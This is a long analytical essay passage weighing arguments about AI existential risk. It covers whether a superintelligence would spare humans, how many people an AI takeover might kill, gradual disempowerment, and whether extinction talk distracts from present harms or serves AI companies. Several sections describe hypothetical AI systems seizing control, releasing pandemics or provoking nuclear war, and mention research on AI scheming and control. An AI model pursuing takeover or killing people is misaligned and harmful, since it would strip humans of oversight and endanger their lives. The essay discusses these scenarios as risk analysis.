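In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not spare people merely because doing so would take little of its energy. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy if it left a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77, and he won't give that away just because he can afford it.

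People couldn't count on earning the sunlight through work either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it doesn't guarantee that a worker will produce enough to pay for their own food.

Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim he was targeting, that humans are safe because the solar system is large. It does not refute Greenblatt's claim that an AI might want humans to live, because Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted.

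In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way, and that most ways of caring a little would turn out badly. It might edit people to suit its other preferences, as kind humans might edit painful parasites out of nature. It might value all animals nearly as much as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or it might govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

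In an earlier exchange with Soares, Christiano objected that kindness doesn't normally work like this, because people who find that a creature hates their help will usually try something else. Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them. The argument that caring is a narrow target does much more to show that survivors would have a bad future than to show that nobody would survive, since people are still alive in several of the website's own examples. Yudkowsky and Soares consider even those outcomes unlikely.

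A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a more serious problem. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than one per cent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer that humanity live, yet want an extra galaxy more. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a small share of whatever it owns, however rich it becomes. He pointed out that hardly anyone would kill everybody on Earth to gain a galaxy. Humans do seem to care in this way, but whether training would produce AI systems that do is an open question, and much of his estimate depends on the answer.

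### Why a takeover could still kill billions

An AI's slight concern for humans would not protect them much if killing people made a takeover more likely to succeed. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict between powerful AI systems. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but if two equally matched AIs are fighting over the same resources, the one that waits could lose most of them. Weaker systems might also kill people to carry out a threat, or because they had no other way to stop humans from striking back.

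Failed takeover attempts could be deadly too. Greenblatt noted that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from releasing a pandemic. Another commenter suggested that an AI could trick governments into a nuclear war and rebuild with robots afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

Greenblatt takes some comfort from human coups, which tend to kill few people because bloodshed provokes resistance. A critic replied that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule over. The critic also saw a tension in Greenblatt's position. An AI can most safely leave humans alone if it very quickly becomes much stronger than they are, but Greenblatt is among those who find such a sudden leap least plausible. If AI systems gain power slowly, humans remain a threat to them for longer.

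Greenblatt answered that an AI that gained power slowly would be unwise to start killing early, because people would respond more forcefully, and that by the end it would no longer need to. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AIs already controlled the world when they released their biological weapons. This is a good answer for an AI that can safely wait, but it works less well if several AIs are racing one another, since any of them might lose by waiting.

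Levin writes in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that humans would fight back, so superintelligence would probably end up killing either very few people or nearly all of them. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Greenblatt's.

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have roughly a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction: 15 per cent from industrial growth, about 5 per cent from the takeover itself, and about 4 per cent from an AI that actively wants to harm humans. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points to the average death toll and brings it to around half of humanity. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and the figures are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

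### The comparison with Putin

Greenblatt thinks the word "notkilleveryoneism" is misleading when used by someone who doesn't expect a takeover to kill everyone. He compares this to someone saying they work on stopping Vladimir Putin from killing everybody in the United States. Asked whether they expect that, the person says no, although it might happen if Putin took over the world. They mostly want to keep him from gaining more power, because that could lead to a war that kills more than ten million people. Everything they say may be true, but the description of their work gives a false impression of what they fear. The comparison is only about wording, and Greenblatt doesn't mean that the two dangers are alike.

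Byrnes accepted part of this and changed his sentence to say that doomers are unhappy about "the possibility of" AI killing all humans. He said he doesn't use the word "notkilleveryoneism" himself, though he does write about "extinction risk". After a quick search of his writing, he found nothing else to change, because he had nearly always called extinction a serious risk without giving a probability.

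He also tried to narrow the disagreement. As he understood it, people may call their problem "notkilleveryoneism", and they may separately claim that the chance of some existential catastrophe is above 90 per cent, but they should not treat that figure as the chance of everyone dying. Greenblatt's objection went further. He did not object to people who had weighed the counterarguments and still thought extinction likely, but he thought others should be careful with the name even if they attached no number to it.

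His test is too strict for names in general. Most of the suspicious parcels a bomb squad examines are harmless, but its name isn't misleading, because the squad exists to deal with bombs. Likewise, "notkilleveryoneism" can be a fair name for work whose main purpose is to prevent extinction, even if extinction is not the most likely result of a takeover. But it doesn't suit the work of someone who would try just as hard to prevent a takeover that killed nobody.

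Greenblatt also suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares speak more confidently about extinction than they should. Under his own post, Soares wrote that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid, and that he hadn't thought much about such cases. He denied misleading anyone, because he expects everybody's body to be destroyed either way. He argued that people who believe in an afterlife also warn their friends about deadly dangers without mentioning it. This defence is reasonable if the only survivors are brain scans sold to aliens. It would not cover people who went on living under AI rule, but Soares considers that outcome improbable.

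### Whose priorities would change

The chance of extinction through an AI takeover depends heavily on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a takeover is 30 per cent and the chance that a takeover kills everyone is 40 per cent. The chance of extinction through takeover is then 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12 per cent, and the chance of a takeover that leaves survivors is 18 per cent. The table keeps the chance of a takeover at 30 per cent and changes only the chance that it kills everyone.

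| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Extinction | Takeover with survivors | Any takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 27% | 30% |
| 40% | 12% | 18% | 30% |
| 90% | 27% | 3% | 30% |

This number matters a lot to someone who cares only about preventing extinction. If they put the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 5 per cent, AI is the greater danger in the second and third rows but not in the first. For someone who wants humans to remain in control of their future, the risk from AI is 30 per cent in every row.

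Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares all care a lot about who controls the future, which helps explain why none of them has studied very thoroughly whether a takeover would kill everyone. Greenblatt says that if the chance of extinction given takeover were 90 per cent rather than 10, this probably shouldn't change what people do by much. Christiano finds the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Soares is mainly concerned with what could become of the rest of the universe, which humanity would lose even if people survived the takeover.

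People who care mostly about those now alive would look at expected deaths. If there is a 30 per cent chance of takeover, and a takeover kills half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates, the expected toll is 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people. If every takeover killed everyone, it would be 2.4 billion. Either figure would justify an enormous effort to prevent takeover. But the lower one also gives them a reason to fund protection against pandemics, which could save lives even if it failed to stop a takeover, but would be pointless if everyone would die anyway.

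How likely a takeover is to kill everyone matters most to people who expect AI to end up in control and to treat humans well. For them, it is almost the only question. A commenter under Soares's post argued that the general public is in a similar position, since most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. If death is much less certain than Yudkowsky says in interviews, some of his listeners are becoming alarmed for a reason that is partly wrong. Soares doubted that people would hold such narrow preferences after thinking about it, but a warning should be accurate given the preferences its listeners have now.

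### Losing control without a takeover

Humans might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could gradually lose its influence even if each AI system did what its owner asked and there were no sudden jump in AI's abilities.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Most people can afford coffee because somebody needs their work and pays them for it.

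The process begins when AI does most jobs better or more cheaply than people. A company that insists on human staff and careful human oversight loses business to competitors that don't. Workers and employers see less reason to invest in skills that machines will soon have, which makes people even easier to replace. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People might therefore see the early stages as a boom and have little reason to resist.

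As wages disappear, most people lose their power as consumers. In the milder version, they stay comfortable, perhaps because they own shares or receive a government income, but they have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities, and they could die without anyone having decided to kill them. Comparative advantage would not prevent this, for the reason Yudkowsky gives.

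Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens some leverage. A state that lived on the profits of AI could neglect its citizens, as an oil-rich state can, because it would hardly need their taxes. An automated police force would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without humans.

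People would try to use one of these institutions to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile use their growing profits to lobby against regulation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part of the process to a chain from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. That may well be the best option, but it relies on the same government support that Kulveit and colleagues think could leave citizens powerless.

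If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough. An obedient AI can still help a company replace its workers or a government ignore voters. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a route to catastrophe that relies less on AI replacing people. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a sudden large event such as a takeover destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until another shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

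She builds this account from harms that AI ethics researchers already study. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. None of these would end civilisation on its own, but each can make the others worse.

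Suppose that after years of convincing fakes, people distrust both the news and their government. Then a cyberattack shuts down several banks. The government announces that deposits are safe, but many people assume the announcement is another fake and rush to withdraw their money. Other banks fail, food distributors can't pay their suppliers, and shortages lead to riots. If people had trusted the announcement, society might have recovered within a week. The final shock can be quite small, so looking only for one enormous threat would miss the danger.

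Kasirzadeh's account does not easily explain why such a collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and financial crises, and survivors could rebuild without AI. Unlike a broken banking system, a superintelligent opponent could stop them from rebuilding.

### How capable would AI have to be?

Gradual disempowerment requires very capable AI, though not a single superintelligence that defeats everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will outcompete humans in almost all of their roles in society, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Anyone who doubts, as Pinker and Newport do, that AI will get that far soon has nearly as much reason to doubt this scenario as the one in which a superintelligence kills everyone. If people were still needed for a fairly large set of important jobs, they could still strike, pay taxes and refuse orders.

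The two scenarios still have different requirements. A machine can take someone's job if it is cheap and good enough, even if it isn't a better scientist or strategist than every human. This process also doesn't require hidden goals or a successful attack. Someone who thinks training mostly works and developers would catch a scheming AI therefore has an answer to much of Yudkowsky's argument, but to hardly any of this one.

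Kasirzadeh's account assumes the least about how capable AI will become. She says her argument holds for AGI, superintelligence, and narrower systems with extreme abilities in particular fields, and many of the harms she starts from already exist. Those weaker assumptions make it harder to explain why people couldn't recover. Kulveit and colleagues can explain this more easily, because by the end of the process they describe, humans have lost the economic and political means to reverse it.

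Jedlička has a different objection to both accounts. He thinks they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and they describe feedback that makes the danger grow but none that slows it. He expects fear of what AI might do to provoke political movements and serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems exist. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which new technology may open a door but people decide whether to go through it.

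Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't, so people might see the danger clearly and still fail to stop it. Jedlička is right that this isn't inevitable, since governments can change the rules of competition for everyone in their territory. But strikes, votes and protests work best while employers and states still need people, and in the wage model many workers are earning more than ever during that period, so they may have less reason to act.

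## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms or serve AI companies?

Many researchers in AI ethics think that warnings about extinction do damage now, whatever a superintelligence might do later. They make two claims that are easily confused. The first, the distraction argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. The second is that AI companies encourage such talk because they gain from it. Either claim could be true without the other. An honest scientist's warning could displace news coverage of unfair hiring software, and a company's cynical warning could fail to distract anybody.

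### The distraction argument

The argument became prominent in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety called for extinction risk to be a global priority. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply). *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, made the argument more fully. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three worked at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

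The critics wanted people to work on harms such as mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse, biased decision-making and the effect of AI on workers. They argued that calling extinction a global priority makes other problems a lower priority, because governments pass only so many laws each year, academics cannot study every risk, and funders have to choose. Public debate also tends to settle on one subject, they said, because people take cues from one another about what to worry about.

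Richards and colleagues objected only to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not want research on that risk to stop, and they granted that talk of a rogue superintelligence gets policymakers interested in AI safety, though they worried that such an emotive subject might backfire.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is now the best-known defender of the argument. She used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her in 2020 for a paper about the financial cost of large language models, their environmental harm and their tendency to promote racism. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she had asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered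 that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, makes the argument on moral grounds. In remarks reproduced in the blog post *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whom AI systems already endanger or harm, including low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She says that acting only when a threat reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that earlier threats to everyone else did not matter.

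Whittaker objects to whose danger counts as an emergency, and her objection does not depend on extinction being unlikely. Preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone would protect low-wage workers as much as anyone. But if a government ignored biased welfare software for ten years and then acted within a month of a warning about extinction, she would have grounds for complaint even if the warning was correct.

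### How much depends on the probability

Richards and colleagues' version does depend on extinction being unlikely. They compare fear of rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however improbable, would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinite, so that one danger outweighs all others. As an example of a saner approach, they cite asteroids. A large impact could end humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing one because it is improbable and other problems are more pressing.

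The comparison is a good objection to arguments that rely on an infinite loss, but few notkilleveryoneists need such an argument. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the expected deaths would number 80, and almost any present harm would deserve more money. People therefore disagree about priorities largely because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

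Richards and colleagues thought extinction very unlikely because people would see the danger coming. They wrote that before an AI could do without humans, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene. If they are right, it is safe to leave extinction for later, but not if people would automate all of these industries for profit and notice the danger too late.

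Some people who rank extinction first also take other harms seriously. Alex Turner says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, which are on the critics' list of harms, and he still considers extinction the greater danger. Others are more dismissive. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes an interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he considered the replacement of humans as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

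Remarks like these show what some influential people would give up if they had to choose. Researchers can separately study whether society has actually given it up.

### Attention, research and lawmakers' time

"Attention" here covers at least three things: public concern, researchers' work and lawmakers' time. A person can worry about both extinction and present harms, and a single paper can help with both, but a committee can't devote the hours it spends on rogue AI to anything else. A finding about public opinion therefore doesn't show whether talk of extinction diverts researchers or lawmakers from present harms.

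Extinction can take a larger share of the attention given to AI without leaving less for present harms, because the total can also grow. Suppose a committee holds ten days of hearings on AI a year, two on extinction and eight on present harms. Then a frightening warning makes AI a bigger issue. If the committee now holds twenty days of hearings and spends eight on extinction, present harms get twelve. If it still holds ten and spends six on extinction, present harms get four.

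### Public worry

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for each before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

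Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as biased algorithms. This is evidence against the idea that fear of extinction drives out other fears. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. But survey respondents can say they are very concerned about every risk, while a news programme has to leave stories out. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas critics are complaining about years of coverage. And people's stated concerns don't show which causes they would donate to or vote on.

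Researchers could test more rigorously whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms by looking at the coverage of September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They could count newspaper articles about surveillance, data centres and AI in schools in the weeks before and after, and see whether the number fell.

One critic's own examples suggest that talk of extinction has not stopped people from noticing present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to bans on AI in classrooms and mass opposition to data centres, and describes a growing consensus across party lines. That consensus formed during more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction, though the opposition might have grown faster without those warnings.

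### What researchers publish

*Whose Safety?* provides the best figures on research. Mírian Silva, of the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro, of the Data & Society Research Institute, collected 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into classes such as safety and ethics, then coded the safety and ethics papers in more detail. The resulting set contained 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

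The distraction argument would lead one to expect research on ethics to shrink as research on safety grew. The two classes did grow at very different speeds:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in number in 2025, but the number of ethics papers still nearly quadrupled over the period, and their share of a much larger total was higher at the end than at the start. Ethics researchers also came to publish a larger share of their papers outside the three specialised ethics conferences, which carried 40 per cent of those papers in the first half of the period and 32 per cent in the second.

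The figures can't show what would have happened without the boom in safety research. Some of the effort that went into those 1,282 papers might have gone into studying discrimination, or into faster image recognition. To find out, somebody would have to follow individual researchers and grants and count how many moved from one subject to another.

Silva and Oduro also found little work on the catastrophic risks for which AI safety is best known. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3 per cent) were mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems (14 papers), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), ways of controlling a system that may be misaligned (2) or biological risks (1). Almost three quarters dealt with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), attacks meant to expose a model's faults, or alignment training.

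With so few papers about catastrophe, the subject probably takes up little of the research time at these conferences. But the figure of 28 is probably far too low to cover all the work inspired by fear of catastrophe. Each paper was assigned only one main subject, so a study that looked inside a model for signs of deception might count as interpretability. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and industry reports. The investigations of Claude's break-ins, for example, appeared as reports by Anthropic and a government institute, so a similar study from an earlier year would have been left out.

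Silva and Oduro were mainly concerned with anti-Black racism. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in the title or abstract, six of them only in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because they classified most work on social bias as ethics. But only 77 of the ethics papers, or 1.8 per cent, named these communities. That number is a lower limit, since the model missed abstracts that used phrases such as "dark-skinned patients", and nobody coded the full texts.

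To get around the problem of definitions, Silva and Oduro also looked at the words researchers used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Several papers showed that filters for removing toxic language work badly for people who write in African American English, but described this as an ethics problem. An engineer who builds such filters and reads only safety research could easily miss these papers.

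Researchers in the two fields also look for different evidence. About 94 per cent of safety papers used automated measurements, while roughly one per cent used data from participants and fewer still used data from systems in actual use. Only 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. This gap in what safety researchers study was just as wide in the early years, when there were hardly any safety papers, so growing alarm about extinction probably did not create it.

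### Lawmakers' time

The distraction argument is most plausible for legislation, because legislative time is so limited, but no comparable study shows how extinction talk affects lawmaking. The Senate hearing of May 2023 is evidence against the argument, since Senator Blumenthal used Altman's old warning to bring up jobs. One hearing proves little, but it illustrates how a frightening claim can get lawmakers' attention without stopping them from discussing other concerns.

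Talk of extinction might affect what rules cover more than how much time people spend on present harms. Silva and Oduro examined the safety frameworks in which leading AI companies promise precautions once a model reaches certain abilities. These frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few commit the company to do anything if its model systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do include discrimination. When a law requires companies to publish their frameworks, as New York's now does, what they choose to include becomes a public matter.

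Rules against one danger can also make another worse, even if legislators have unlimited time to address both. In 2023 Richards and colleagues gave the example of a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models. Such a ban might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but outsiders would find it harder to inspect models, and small companies would find it harder to compete with large ones.

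A proper test of the argument would compare bills, hearings and enforcement budgets before and after big waves of alarm about extinction, preferably in several countries. If work on surveillance or discrimination fell after such a wave while the total amount of AI legislation stayed the same, that would be much better evidence of distraction than critics have offered so far.

### What companies might gain

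Critics who suspect the companies' motives disagree about what the companies want. Some accuse them of hype. A company that says its product might outwit humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily clever, which might persuade customers that it can handle routine business tasks. Gebru argues that the heads of AI companies should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but instead market them as "superpowerful" and "superintelligent", as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

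Others accuse the companies of using talk of extinction to deflect attention. Lennard finds it suspicious that Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing. She thinks speculating about what they really believe is a waste of time, because talk of existential risk is convenient for them either way. But her argument depends on such talk distracting people, and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against this, at least as far as public worry is concerned.

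The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected established US airlines from competition by not approving a single new trunk carrier, or major airline, in forty years. If governments decided that only a few trusted companies could safely build advanced AI, the leading companies could benefit in the same way.

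Gebru told Duran that the warnings carry a similar coded message, that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anybody else does. But she mostly uses the term "regulatory capture" for something different. According to Democracy Now!, she says the companies lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts cannot hold them liable under existing laws.

The two schemes call for opposite policies. A company that wants to shut out competitors needs strict, enforced rules, such as a licence that small firms can't afford, while one that wants to police itself needs weak rules or none. Since a company pursuing either scheme, or neither, could give speeches about extinction, its lobbying records are better evidence of its aims. They could show whether it supported licences, opposed liability, or accepted rules that would cost it more than its rivals.

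Gebru also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up the warnings because they were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She adds that they are now using the warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Both claims could be true at different times. But if selling shares and not selling them both count as evidence of the same motive, her theory is as hard to refute as Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky's is.

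Ball's essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, does not assume that AI companies are cynical. Ball argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. It has spread a myth of super-smart men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and the idea that technical progress is as inevitable as a law of nature. The myth has been so successful that the companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Ball is dismayed that journalists asked so little about where the September warnings came from and assumed that people who make the technology must know best.

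This fits the researchers' behaviour better than a marketing plot does, since many of them seem genuinely frightened. It is also a good criticism of journalists. Building language models makes someone an expert on training them, but not on how governments would respond to a crisis or whether a machine could run a power grid without human help. The extinction argument depends on both kinds of knowledge.

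### Alexander's rebuttal

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the stories about hype, deflection and regulatory capture as "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence about outsiders includes a 2024 survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. He also names Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, so Bengio is the better example. Alexander's own account makes clear that Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn about AI.

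People who left AI companies support Alexander's case because some of them risked their own money to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, refused to promise OpenAI that he would not criticise it, even though this could have lost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is hard to explain as an attempt to raise the share price. Meanwhile, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried.

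These examples show that the fear is common among people who gain nothing from it. They don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because they don't compare both groups' answers to the same question. But Alexander's argument doesn't require equal concern, since a fear shared by thousands of academics can't be merely a story that a few companies made up.

His history of Amodei is even better evidence. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the risk from superintelligence. He did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate as their number grew. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with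 an international body. Musk's answer to Gebru in 2015 fits this pattern, although she tells the story for a different purpose.

So Amodei did not invent the danger to sell shares in 2026. He could still have become more willing to mention it once it was useful to his company, as a sincerely religious politician may talk about God more often before an election. Alexander's own source suggests that such motives can coexist. Hedley recalled that when he presented the idea of a coalition, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

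The events of September lend some support to the claim that a plot would be foolish. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the warnings, which counts against the idea that the purpose was to raise them. The alarm also began with Coxon's resignation, an unlikely way for a company to start a marketing campaign. But a few days of share prices are weak evidence about long-term gains from regulation. A compulsory slowdown could benefit the leading companies by making it harder for others to catch up, even if investors disliked it at first.

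The evidence therefore refutes the claim that companies made up the fear, but not the claim that they try to profit from it. Alexander is mainly answering the first claim, and he goes too far in treating every story about corporate motives as equally false.

### The TESCREAL account

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has an explanation for why the same people both fear superintelligence and try to build it. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, their followers hope to improve or replace the human body through technology, expect superintelligence, want minds to spread through space, or give great weight to the far future.

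In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says that the acronym arose as a convenience, because the same people were involved in several of the movements and spelling out each person's links in their paper became unmanageable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, had links to many of the movements. Gebru says in the same discussion that she was mainly interested in eugenics, the movement to breed supposedly better humans, and its influence on the pursuit of AGI.

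According to Torres (2026) in *AI Safety, Explained*, the early members of these movements wanted humans to become a new species and fill the universe with trillions of digital people. They needed very powerful technology to do this, and they realised that the same technology could destroy the world. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up whole fields of research. Torres says Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because it would have meant giving up utopia as well. They set out to make the technology safe instead, and the field of AI safety grew out of that effort.

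According to Torres, the field's vocabulary still reflects this purpose. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent the cosmic utopia, so never building superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe. On this reading, "alignment" means getting the superintelligence to deliver the utopia. Torres calls the ultimate aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist" because posthumans would replace ordinary humans, but applies this label only to the field as traditionally conceived.

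Torres's account explains why people who are terrified of superintelligence might still build it, which the marketing story does not. If they believe that superintelligence is the way to paradise and that somebody will build it anyway, they may want to get there first. The account also fits Alexander's evidence about Amodei, because Torres expects the fear to be older than the companies.

Torres's criticism fits notkilleveryoneism less well, because Yudkowsky's standard, that there be any survivors, has nothing to do with utopia. Torres can reply that this is only the minimum Yudkowsky would accept, and that he has also written of a "glorious transhumanist future". Both points are true, but someone who only wants their children to survive can support the minimum and ignore the rest.

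The history also doesn't affect whether the argument's premises are true. What Bostrom hoped for in 2002, for example, has no bearing on whether training gives AI systems the wrong goals. Silva and Oduro explain that the link to eugenics is partly through ideas of IQ and general intelligence, but the extinction argument doesn't need those ideas, just as it doesn't need the single scale of intelligence that Pinker objects to.

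The TESCREAL account most strongly challenges the idea that everyone who wants to "save humanity" wants the same thing. If an obedient superintelligence offered people the chance to live as computer programs, and after two centuries everyone had accepted, some transhumanists would call that a triumph, while Torres would say that humanity had died out. Experiments on language models couldn't settle this disagreement, and a voter might reasonably want to know which future a research institute has in mind before it receives public money.

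### What a motive can show

A locksmith has an obvious motive to say that burglaries are increasing, so a sensible customer would check the police figures. If the locksmith would say the same thing whatever the figures were, the customer has learned nothing about burglary, and so has no reason to conclude that burglaries are falling.

For the same reason, Anthropic's interests can't discredit evidence from elsewhere. A reader who distrusts everything AI companies say can still study the UK AI Security Institute's replays of the Claude attack, or the reasoning of academics who never worked for one of those companies.

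Critics of the extinction argument also have possible motives. LeCun's company might suffer if governments restricted AI, and one of the writers who called extinction a distraction in 2023 works for Google. Neither fact shows that they are wrong. People who think a motive settles the matter would have to dismiss both LeCun and Amodei, without learning anything about superintelligence.

Suspicion is more useful where the public depends on a company's word. When Anthropic withholds evidence from a report on how fast its models are improving, outsiders have to trust its reasons, and its commercial interests are a good reason to let an independent body see that evidence. Suspicion is also useful when companies help draft laws. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Donald Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but he doesn't want Anthropic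 and OpenAI to design the rules. People can agree with him whether they think the danger of extinction is large, small or imaginary.

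## What should the words "AI safety" cover?

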